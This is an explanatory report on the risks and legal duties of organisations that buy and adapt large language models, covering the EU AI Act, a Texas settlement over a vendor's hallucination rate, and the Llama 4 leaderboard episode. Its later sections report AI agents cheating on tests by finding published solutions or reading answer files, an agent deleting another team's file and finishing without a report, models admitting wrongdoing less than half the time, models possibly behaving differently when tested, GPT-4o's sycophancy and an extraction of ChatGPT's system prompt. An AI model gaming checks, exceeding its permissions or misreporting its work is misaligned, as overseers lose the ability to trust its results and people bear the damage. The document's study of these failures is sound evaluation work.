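# Assessing and adapting large language models: risks and legal duties for the organisations that deploy them

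## Who builds, adapts and uses a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, and the finished model can summarise a report, draft a letter or write code, although it was not designed specifically for any of these tasks. Few organisations develop such a model themselves. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of US dollars to develop from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Hospitals, banks and public offices generally buy a model from a specialist company and adapt it to their own work.

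The developer has usually not tested the adapted product, which leaves the buyer with three questions. What evidence does it need to gather itself, beyond what the seller supplies? How does each way of adapting a model change the risk of using it? How much can the buyer change before it takes on the legal duties of a company that makes models or AI products? The most detailed answer to the last question is in the European Union's AI Act, which gives different duties to different actors.

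### From the developer to the user

Training starts with a network of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network. Whenever the output is wrong, the training software shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The weights hold whatever the model has learned, and they normally stay fixed once training stops.

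After pre-training, a model will continue almost any text in a plausible way, including insults. The developer therefore trains it further. People write or rate sample answers, and the training software rewards the kinds of answer they prefer. This stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a developer that trains its model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

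Engineers often use "base model" to mean only the model that pre-training produces, which buyers seldom see. For a buyer, the base model is the model as supplied, including its safety training, before the buyer changes it.

To be useful in an office, a model needs at least a window to type in, and usually also filters for harmful content and connections to other software. The model and these parts together make up an AI system. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface and web access. Developers sell such systems themselves, but they also let other companies build them. Some offer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send text to the model and get the output back. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and their models are called "open-weight".

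For example, a software firm might pay for access to a developer's model, build a household claims assistant on it and sell the assistant to insurers. An insurer buys the assistant, adapts it to its own policies and gives it to its claims handlers. A handler types in a question about a burst pipe, gets a draft reply and sends a letter to the policyholder. The policyholder doesn't use the model but bears the consequences if the letter is wrong.

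Real supply chains have more links than this. Williams and colleagues also list the cloud companies that rent out computing power, the suppliers of training data, and the online hubs that host models for others to use. One company can have several roles. OpenAI, for example, develops models and also runs a store for applications based on them. Many firms and individuals adapt models, because this takes far less capital than developing one. Williams and colleagues put their number in the thousands. One hub, Hugging Face, reportedly hosted over 900,000 models when they wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones.

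Each organisation in the supply chain knows only some of the relevant facts about the product. The developer knows how it trained the model but has never seen the insurer's policy wordings. The insurer knows its policies and customers but little about the training. A firm that modifies a model may therefore weaken a safeguard without noticing, and the developer cannot foresee every modification its customers will make.

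The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the firms that build systems on them, with an exemption for some open-source models, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements and the kinds of data used to develop it. Developers owe it to the firm that builds the system, so an insurer that only uses the assistant depends on what the software firm passes on.

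An organisation that buys a product built on a language model can also have obligations under the model developer's own rules, even if it has never dealt with the developer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, applies to businesses that build on its Claude models and to the end users of their products. For recommendations in certain high-risk areas, such as insurance underwriting, it requires that a qualified person review the output before anyone relies on it and that the individual concerned be told that AI was involved.

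### Four ways to adapt a model

The insurer can fit the assistant to its work with a system prompt, retrieval, fine-tuning, tools or a combination of these. A useful distinction between them is whether they change the model's weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary of the model there. It defines the model as the trained parameters (the weights) and the architecture that uses them, and assigns the other components to the system.

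A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation begins. The insurer's prompt might tell the assistant to answer only questions about household claims, to cite the clause it relies on, and never to promise payment. The prompt is input, like the handler's question, and does not change the model's weights. In a bought product, the software firm may write and control the prompt, perhaps with a box where the insurer can add its own instructions. Each can rewrite its own part in minutes. Instructions steer the output but do not guarantee it, so the assistant may still occasionally promise payment.

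Retrieval supplies the model with facts. When the handler asks about the burst pipe, a search program looks through the insurer's policy wordings and claims manual and adds passages that seem relevant to the model's input, along with the question. The weights again stay the same, and Sun and colleagues treat the document store as part of the system. The insurer decides which documents go in and who keeps them current. This matters because the assistant's answers can change or go out of date even when nobody has touched the model or the prompt, for example if someone forgets to replace last year's policy wording.

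Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. The insurer might collect 5,000 of its old claims letters, each with the facts of the claim, and train the model on them until the model's drafts resemble what an experienced handler would write. Some methods instead leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, that alters their effect. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model because it consists of trained parameters and does nothing by itself.

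The insurer chooses the examples, but its control over the result depends on how it obtained the model. It can train an open-weight model on its own machines and keep the new weights. If the model sits behind an API, the training usually happens on computers run by the developer or a cloud company, and the insurer sees only the new version's outputs. Either way, the insurer has to test the outputs to find out what the model has learned, because weights can't be compared line by line like two versions of a prompt. The developer's safety training is also in the weights, so training on the insurer's letters can affect how the model refuses requests.

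Tools let the model's output trigger actions in other software. The software firm writes code that recognises a request in the model's output, such as to look up a claim, carries it out, and returns the result to the model as new input. An insurer might connect the assistant to its claims database first, then to e-mail, and eventually to the payments system. Adding a tool does not require changing the model's weights, although some developers fine-tune a model to use a particular tool. The insurer controls the assistant mainly through permissions, which determine which records it can open, how large a payment it can start, and whether a person must approve the payment. A handler can correct an error in a draft before it is sent, but without an approval step, a wrong payment leaves the account before anyone checks it.

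The assistant becomes what the industry calls an AI agent when it has enough tools, and software that lets it plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says on its help pages for the Act that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface.

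### Capability, behaviour and risk

A capability is something a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The word is in quotation marks because the model need not literally try. If the claims assistant can work out from a policy and a plumber's report whether an exclusion applies, it has that capability, even though its system prompt forbids it to give an opinion on cover.

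Behaviour is what a model tends to do, and researchers often call such tendencies propensities. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but is biased by gender or age. Its allocations are unfair or inefficient, although it could produce the best ones if gender and age were not factors. The claims assistant could fail in the same way if it can read every exclusion correctly but tends to agree with whatever the handler seems to expect.

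Romero-Alvarado and colleagues add that capabilities and tendencies affect success differently. In their mathematical model, the chance of success at a task rises steadily with the relevant capability. For a tendency, the chance is highest within a middle range and falls on either side. If the insurer's assistant is too ready to answer when a policy is unclear, it will invent cover that the policy does not give. If it is too reluctant, it will refer every claim to a supervisor and be of little use to the insurer. Whether a more cautious model is better therefore depends on the task, and the right amount of caution for a claims department may be wrong for a marketing team.

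The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on an AI model, warns that models can also develop tendencies nobody set out to teach them. A buyer therefore cannot infer everything a model will do from a list of what its developer trained it to do.

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, and both depend on how the model is used. As an invented example, suppose the assistant misreads an exclusion in one claim out of a hundred and the insurer handles 10,000 claims a month, which makes 100 misreadings. If handlers check every draft and catch nine errors in ten, ten wrong letters reach policyholders. If the insurer drops the check and the assistant sends its letters directly, all 100 do. Policyholders are then ten times as likely to receive a wrong letter, although the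 model's capabilities and tendencies are the same. Severity varies separately. A wrong refusal over a cracked basin costs the policyholder little, while one over a flooded house may leave a family with nowhere to live.

A risk assessment of the base model does not carry over to every use. A developer might judge its model low-risk for general office writing, with a person reading each draft. An insurer might then adapt the model to write letters to people whose homes have flooded. The insurer's prompt, documents and training examples can all change how the model behaves, and its tools give the outputs effects they did not have before. Sun and colleagues note that even when a model passes rigorous safety assessments, the system built on it may behave in ways that do not fit the model's intended performance.

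The European *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, likewise identifies sources of large-scale risk both in the model and outside it. It lists the model's capabilities and propensities, then its access to tools, the level of human oversight, and use for applications that do not match what the model can do or tends to do.

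The developer's assessment is still useful. If the model handled long documents badly in the developer's tests, the insurer should expect trouble with long policies until its own tests show otherwise. A favourable result is harder to apply to the insurer's use, because it holds only for conditions like those of the test, and the insurer has changed them.

### Provider, deployer and downstream modifier

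An organisation's duties under the AI Act depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark. An organisation that puts an AI system into service under its own name is also a provider, even if the system is only for its own use. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in its work. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the definitions of provider, deployer or risk, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

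In the simplest version of the insurer's case, the developer is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the claims assistant, and the insurer is its deployer. *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the law firm CMS, explains that a model and a system can have different providers, with obligations at both levels.

A downstream modifier is an organisation that changes a model made by someone else and does not act on the maker's behalf. The Act's list of definitions does not include the term, which comes from the Commission's later guidance. If the developer hires a contractor to fine-tune its model, that work remains part of the original model's lifecycle, but an insurer that fine-tunes the model for its own purposes is a downstream modifier. An insurer that only writes a system prompt or fills a document store has changed the system but, by Sun and colleagues' definition,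 not the model. Williams and colleagues' broader term, "downstream developer", also includes those who alter a model's performance with prompts or surrounding software.

One organisation can hold all three roles. Suppose the insurer does without the software firm. It downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on its old letters, builds an assistant with it and puts the assistant into use in its claims department under the company's name. The insurer is then a downstream modifier of the model, the provider of the assistant and, because its own staff use the assistant, the deployer. It does not automatically become the provider of a general-purpose model as well, because the Commission applies a separate test for that, based on how much computing the modification took.

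## A vendor's accuracy claim to Texas hospitals

Buyers often first learn about an AI product's risks from a figure in the seller's marketing. In September 2024 the Attorney General of Texas, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, over an accuracy figure it had advertised. The company sold hospitals a tool that uses a patient's electronic record to write a short summary of their condition and treatment. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time, according to the Attorney General. Doctors, nurses and case managers used the summaries to hand over patients and plan discharges, so an error could reach someone who had not read the full record.

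### The advertised rates and the settlement

Healthcare Dive, citing the settlement, reported that Pieces advertised a rate of under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and under one in 100,000 for "severe" ones. The two limits are equal. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that a model generates. Pieces used its own system to classify hallucinations by severity. Neither Healthcare Dive nor Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), which carried the company's reply, gives Pieces's definitions of "critical" and "severe".

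These rates were a hundred times lower than the one in the company's August 2023 press release. Pieces Technologies (2023) put the severe hallucination rate at less than 0.1%, or one in 1,000, when the tool had written its first million summaries. The headline gave the same figure as a proportion, "<.001", and left out the word "severe". D Magazine reported that just 0.1 percent of the summaries had errors, which is a much stronger claim. The product may have improved after the release. The chief executive said at the time the company was on track for less than one severe error in a million summaries.

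The state alleged that the advertised metrics were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the state's investigation included an interview and extensive written material on the classification system and the calculations. The Attorney General's office did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated. The coverage contains no estimate from the state of its own, so the public does not know the true rate.

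Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate. It objected that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products and dealt only with how the company reported hallucinations. It also pointed out that no industry-wide system existed for classifying hallucinations in summaries of hospital care.

The agreement was an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a company's promise to the state to act in certain ways. Texas law allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) explains, but Pieces paid none. Whenever Pieces uses an accuracy metric in its marketing, it must disclose how it defined and calculated the metric. It must also tell current and future customers about known harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products, and submit to compliance monitoring. The agreement lasts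 five years, although Pieces can ask the state to end it after one.

### How many summaries the claim requires

A hospital that has the definition and the method can work out how much testing such a rate requires. Suppose physicians check n randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucination. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

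To bring the upper bound down to one in 100,000, physicians would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. If they found one, they would have to check about 474,000 in total, and if they found two, about 630,000.

*Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* (Deswal, 2024) describes a study in which clinicians took an average of 92 minutes to label one summary. The table uses that figure to estimate how long it would take to check samples of different sizes.

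| Summaries checked, no severe error found | 95% upper bound on the rate | Time at 92 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% (1 in 100) | 460 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 4,600 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 460,000 hours |

The total in the last row equals about 250 years of full-time work. Summaries from Pieces are short, about 100 words according to Hospital Management, so a clinician could probably check one faster. Even at ten minutes each, checking 300,000 summaries would take 50,000 hours.

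Pieces reduced this work by having software read the summaries first. Its system picked summaries at random, and a second AI model compared them with the medical records and flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed and corrected the flagged summaries. Severe errors that the second model misses never reach a physician, so they aren't counted. The company would need 375,000 summaries without a confirmed error if the model catches eight in ten severe errors, and 600,000 if it catches five in ten. A vendor can estimate the catch rate by planting errors in summaries and counting how many the model flags, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. A hospital should also ask whether the published rate counts errors before or after the physician's correction.

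The 3/n rule holds only if the checked summaries are independent. By August 2023 Pieces had written its million summaries for about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 per patient. If one summary gives the wrong diagnosis, the same patient's next summary may well repeat it. A sample of 300,000 summaries from some 22,000 patients therefore provides less evidence than 300,000 independent summaries would.

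### What counts as a severe error

A company can lower its severe error rate without changing its product if it defines "severe" more narrowly. Abridge, which sells medical documentation software, classes an unsupported claim as major if most clinicians would agree that it would most likely harm care if nobody corrected it, or that it had a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. TORTUS, a competitor, defines major errors more broadly, as those that can affect the patient's diagnosis or management.

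*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a 2025 study of simulated primary care records, includes an error whose grade could depend on how "major" is defined. The AI summary stated that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse. In the record, the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done. The summary reported the treatment correctly but invented the reason. A grader could call this error major under TORTUS's definition, because the next doctor might step up treatment for a disease that was not progressing. Under Abridge's definition, the same grader might well decide that harm was too unlikely for the error to count as major.

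The clinicians in that study found 11 errors in the AI summaries and labelled only this one a hallucination. A company that counts only hallucinations would leave out the other ten errors, as well as any omissions, which may matter more. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of their patients' records. The comments were mostly positive, but when the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. In one serious case of invention, a summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate".

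The hallucination rate also depends on whether the company counts sentences or notes. If 1% of sentences contain a hallucination and a note has 20 sentences, about 18% of notes contain at least one, assuming the errors are independent. The company can truthfully advertise 1%, even though doctors who read whole notes encounter the higher rate.

The choice of cases matters for a similar reason. A random sample is right for estimating an average, but most of its cases will be common ones. If severe errors cluster in patients with long and contradictory records, a hospital that treats many such patients will do worse than average.

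Someone also has to decide whether each error is severe, and a grader who answers to the vendor has a reason to settle doubtful cases in the vendor's favour. A hospital can reduce this problem by having two clinicians grade each summary separately, without knowing who or what wrote it, and by reporting how often they disagree. Pieces was right that it had no common scale to adopt. Bednarczyk et al. (2026) wrote that structured methods for assessing the safety risks of AI-written clinical summaries were still limited. They adapted an engineering method that scores each type of failure by how often it occurs, how severe it is and how easy it is to detect.

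### What clinicians found in a Dutch hospital

Eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital carried out a blinded comparison of this kind in April 2025, reported in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*. They rated 292 pairs of discharge summaries from several departments. In each pair, a physician had written one summary and a language model connected to the hospital's record system had written the other. The clinicians scored each summary on a five-point scale for completeness, correctness and conciseness, and recorded whether they trusted it.

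The total scores of the AI and physicians' summaries did not differ. The AI summaries were less complete, more concise and similarly correct. Both reviewers, however, trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of the AI summaries. They partially trusted another 11.6% of the AI summaries and rejected nine, or 3.1%.

A rejected summary does not necessarily contain a severe hallucination, so the 3.1% rejection rate does not refute the rate Pieces advertised for another product. The study is more useful for showing what a single hospital can measure. Reviewers rejected nine of 292 summaries, so the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%. Even if they had rejected none, the 3/n rule would have put the upper bound at about 1%, a thousand times the rate Pieces advertised.

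Results also vary widely between studies. *CARE* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in medical summaries, cites omission rates from 3–4% in controlled settings to 47% in an evaluation of whole patient visits. The 47% comes from *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Those models are old, and newer ones may omit less, but the range is too wide for a hospital to assume that one study's rate applies to its own system.

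### Why the rate does not carry over to another hospital

Even if Pieces' figure was correct as an average over all its customers, a hospital would still not know its own rate. In a hypothetical set of a million summaries, ten severe errors would be an average of one in 100,000. If one hospital received 20,000 of those summaries and four of the errors, its rate would be one in 5,000, twenty times the average.

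The hospitals using Pieces treated different kinds of patients. According to the 2023 release, staff used the tool in surgery, organ transplantation, intensive care and childbirth, among other areas, and it would soon go live in children's hospitals. Children's Health, in North Texas, later adopted it. Doctors calculate many children's doses from body weight, so an error in a recorded weight can be more dangerous in a children's hospital than on an adult ward.

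The product also differed between customers because Pieces adapted its output to each one. In November 2023, Pieces Technologies announced in *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock* (2023) that it could adapt the output for a single unit, specialty or even physician, and that it had built Amazon's newest generative AI services into its products. An error rate from before such a change is evidence about an earlier version. Smarter Technologies has since bought Pieces and launched a product that links its notes to billing, as it announced in September 2025.

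How carefully staff check the summaries also varies. In the 2023 release, a chief medical officer at Houston Methodist cited the low percentage of edits that clinicians made to the summaries as a sign of quality. Clinicians make few edits when a summary is accurate, but also when they are too busy to compare it with the record. TORTUS avoids this ambiguity in its safety assessment by assuming that no clinician corrects the note. A hospital needs the error rates both before and after checking, because the rate before checking shows how much it relies on its staff to catch errors.

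### What the vendor can measure and a hospital cannot

No single hospital could have tested Pieces' claim in full. The company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, and a sample of 300,000 is less than 6% of that. A vendor can also see a rare failure recur across several hospitals that have each met it only once. Pieces advertised its hallucination rate and also guaranteed it by contract. Such a guarantee gives the company a financial reason to measure carefully, but a hospital can enforce it only if the hospital notices the errors and the contract defines "severe".

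Many hospitals lack the staff or the methods for a large test. DiMe's *Healthcare is building an AI economy without an accountability layer* adds that vendors suffer too, because each buyer asks them for different evidence. Public rankings of general models do not solve the problem, because the people who compile them do not test on a hospital's own records.

A small test is still worth running, because disproving a very low error rate takes far less work than proving it. If severe errors occur once in 100,000 summaries, the chance of finding at least one among 300 is about 0.3%. A hospital that finds one therefore has good reason to doubt that the rate applies to its own patients. If it finds none, it has shown only that its rate is probably below 1%, and it must decide whether that is good enough for the way its staff use the summaries. Checking 300 summaries at ten minutes each takes 50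 hours. A hospital could borrow from the rules US federal agencies already have on testing the AI they buy.

### Enforcement since the settlement

The Pieces case came three months after Paxton announced a new data privacy initiative. George and Newman (2025), in *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy*, describe the initiative as a distinct shift in priorities. Federal enforcement has been similar. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, acted against IntelliVision over claims that its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias.

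The FTC's 2025 case against Workado is closer to the problem hospitals face. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general writing, because its model had been built for academic texts. The final order, from August 2025, prohibits Workado from advertising its detection tools' accuracy without competent and reliable evidence.

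## The Llama 4 leaderboard entry and the model buyers received

Orders like the one against Workado cover what a company says in its own advertising. A buyer who wants a second opinion can look at a public leaderboard, which compares many models under the same conditions. One of the best known is Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena where anyone can put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high score there for a new model, but the score belonged to a version that buyers could not download.

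### Two versions of Maverick

Meta released the weights of two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. The wording was accurate, but readers had to notice the word "experimental" to realise that the score might not apply to the released version.

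The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) recounts that testers soon found Maverick performed differently elsewhere. LMArena then published the questions, answers and votes from more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The answers were long and heavily formatted, and often included emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to suit human preferences, and promised to tighten its own policies. It also tested the released version, which came 32nd. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* notes that older competitors such as GPT-4o ranked above it.

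A Meta spokesperson called the experimental version "chat optimized" and said the company tests all kinds of custom variants, according to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on services that had not yet set up the new models properly, and denied that Meta had trained the models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported.

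### From votes to a rating

LMArena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sport. It assigns each model a rating R, and the gap between two ratings determines how often one model should beat the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance, and a lead of 17 points only 52%. Software finds the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes. If A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats C equally often, A's rating will be about 200 points above C's. The formula then predicts that A would beat C about 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly.

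This works if the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance and if preferences are consistent, so that a model that beats B also beats any model B beats. The second condition can fail when models have different strengths. Voters might prefer A for poems and C for claims letters, and a single rating weights the two by how often visitors ask for each.

Style also affects the votes. The experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth in LMArena's "style control" ranking, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. That was still far above the released version's 32nd place, so the adjustment probably did not remove everything that voters liked about the customised model.

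### Publishing the best of many scores

Meta had tested many versions before the release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million Arena contests and 243 models. It found that LMArena let some developers test several unreleased versions at once and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for images.

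Suppose a developer submits five identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,300. Each copy meets different opponents and voters, so its measured score is typically off by about 10 points. The five scores might be 1,293, 1,308, 1,298, 1,312 and 1,289, which average 1,300. If the developer publishes the 1,312 and withdraws the rest, the model's published rating is 12 points too high, even though nobody has falsified a vote. With typical errors of about 10 points, the best of five scores is on average about 12 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

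Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes the best of several scores exploits that noise. LMArena's objection to the paper's simulations is stronger. The paper mentions a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another, and LMArena pointed out that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assume. It estimated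 a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It also said that any developer could test several versions, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions of a model in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after its release. This only partly removes the bias. If a score rests on 2,000 votes from before the selection and 2,000 from after, roughly half the original error remains.

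Choosing the best of several noisy scores can move a model up a few places, but it probably does not explain the gap between second and 32nd. The larger problem for buyers was that the two rankings were for different models. LMArena argued that private testing is good because it helps developers find their best version, but a buyer benefits only if the developer then sells that version.

### Other gaps between a score and the buyer's task

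Even when the tested model and the purchased one are identical, a high score may be a poor predictor of how well the model will do the buyer's work. One possible reason is contamination, where the training data included the test questions. A contaminated model can repeat answers from its training data but do worse on new questions of the same difficulty. Buyers rarely see the training data, so they can't check a denial such as Al-Dahle's.

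Training a model on questions similar to a test's can also raise its score without a similar improvement on other tasks. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style questions. Raising the share from zero to 70% more than doubled the win rate, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the result may not hold for human votes.

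An agent with internet access can find the answers during the test. The US standards agency NIST calls this "solution contamination". Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. On average the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the web for published solutions, and others read the answer files in the test software. The pass rate was therefore a poor measure of hacking skill, although the test's name suggested that it measured this skill.

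Product specifications can mislead in the same way. Meta advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. A buyer could easily mistake this input limit for a measure of how much text the model understands. The Decoder reported a test by Fiction.live in which models answered questions about long stories. At 120,000 tokens, Scout got 15.6% right and Maverick 28.1%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6%. An insurer with long policy documents would learn more from this test than from the Arena score.

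The Arena votes also have a validity problem, because voters may choose an impressive answer over a correct one. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells training data, so it has an interest in showing that volunteers judge badly, but few of those volunteers would have had a reason to check every fact.

Prompts, tools and scoring rules also change results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis at first rejected multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, Scout's score on the firm's combined index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50, with no change to either model. In Kouremetis's experiment, stricter instructions against cheating cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under at least one of the stricter instructions. A buyer whose prompt and tools differ from the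 tester's should expect different results, which may be worse.

Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. This matters most for tests of conduct, because an employer can learn little from good results if the model behaves well only when a task looks like a test. Buyers can make detection less likely by testing with real cases, in the format their staff would use.

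### How often agents cheat

Cheating also matters outside tests, because an agent that takes forbidden shortcuts in an exercise may do so at work. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats but appears to have completed the task.

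Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent had met the literal goal, so a customer who checked only the free space would have been satisfied.

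The table shows the share of runs in which each agent cheated. The figures come from the tracker's front page and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
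| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These are all recent, capable models from leading developers, yet the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Models from the same developer also differ widely, so a buyer can't judge a model by its developer.

The averages need the same care as the error rates in the Pieces case. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. If a buyer's work resembles that one scenario, the first model would be useless and the second might be tolerable.

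Rankings also depend on the tasks and the versions tested. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for five earlier models on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's three models attempted to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1% (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Gray Swan's tests put the two companies in the opposite order. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because the detection software may have missed some cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time when asked afterwards, so asking an agent is not a substitute for checking its work.

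### A model that changes after purchase

A test result applies to the version tested, and the developer may replace that version without changing the model's name. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April and restored an earlier version.

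OpenAI had not intended this. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted the company's published guidelines, which have a section against sycophancy. An organisation that had tested GPT-4o in March would have had good evidence about a model its staff were no longer using. ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had already received five major updates since launch, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

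A developer can also alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's hidden system prompt before and after the withdrawal, and to have found that the wording differed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI listed changes to its training methods and system prompts among the planned remedies. Customers do not see these changes and may notice only that the answers are different.

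A buyer's exposure depends on how it gets the model. An organisation that downloads open weights and runs them itself keeps the same weights until it chooses to replace them. API customers can sometimes select a dated version, but the developer will eventually retire it. Users of a finished product such as ChatGPT generally get whatever version the developer is running. A buyer in that position can ask for a contract that requires notice of changes, and can keep its test cases to run again.

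### Drawing up a shortlist

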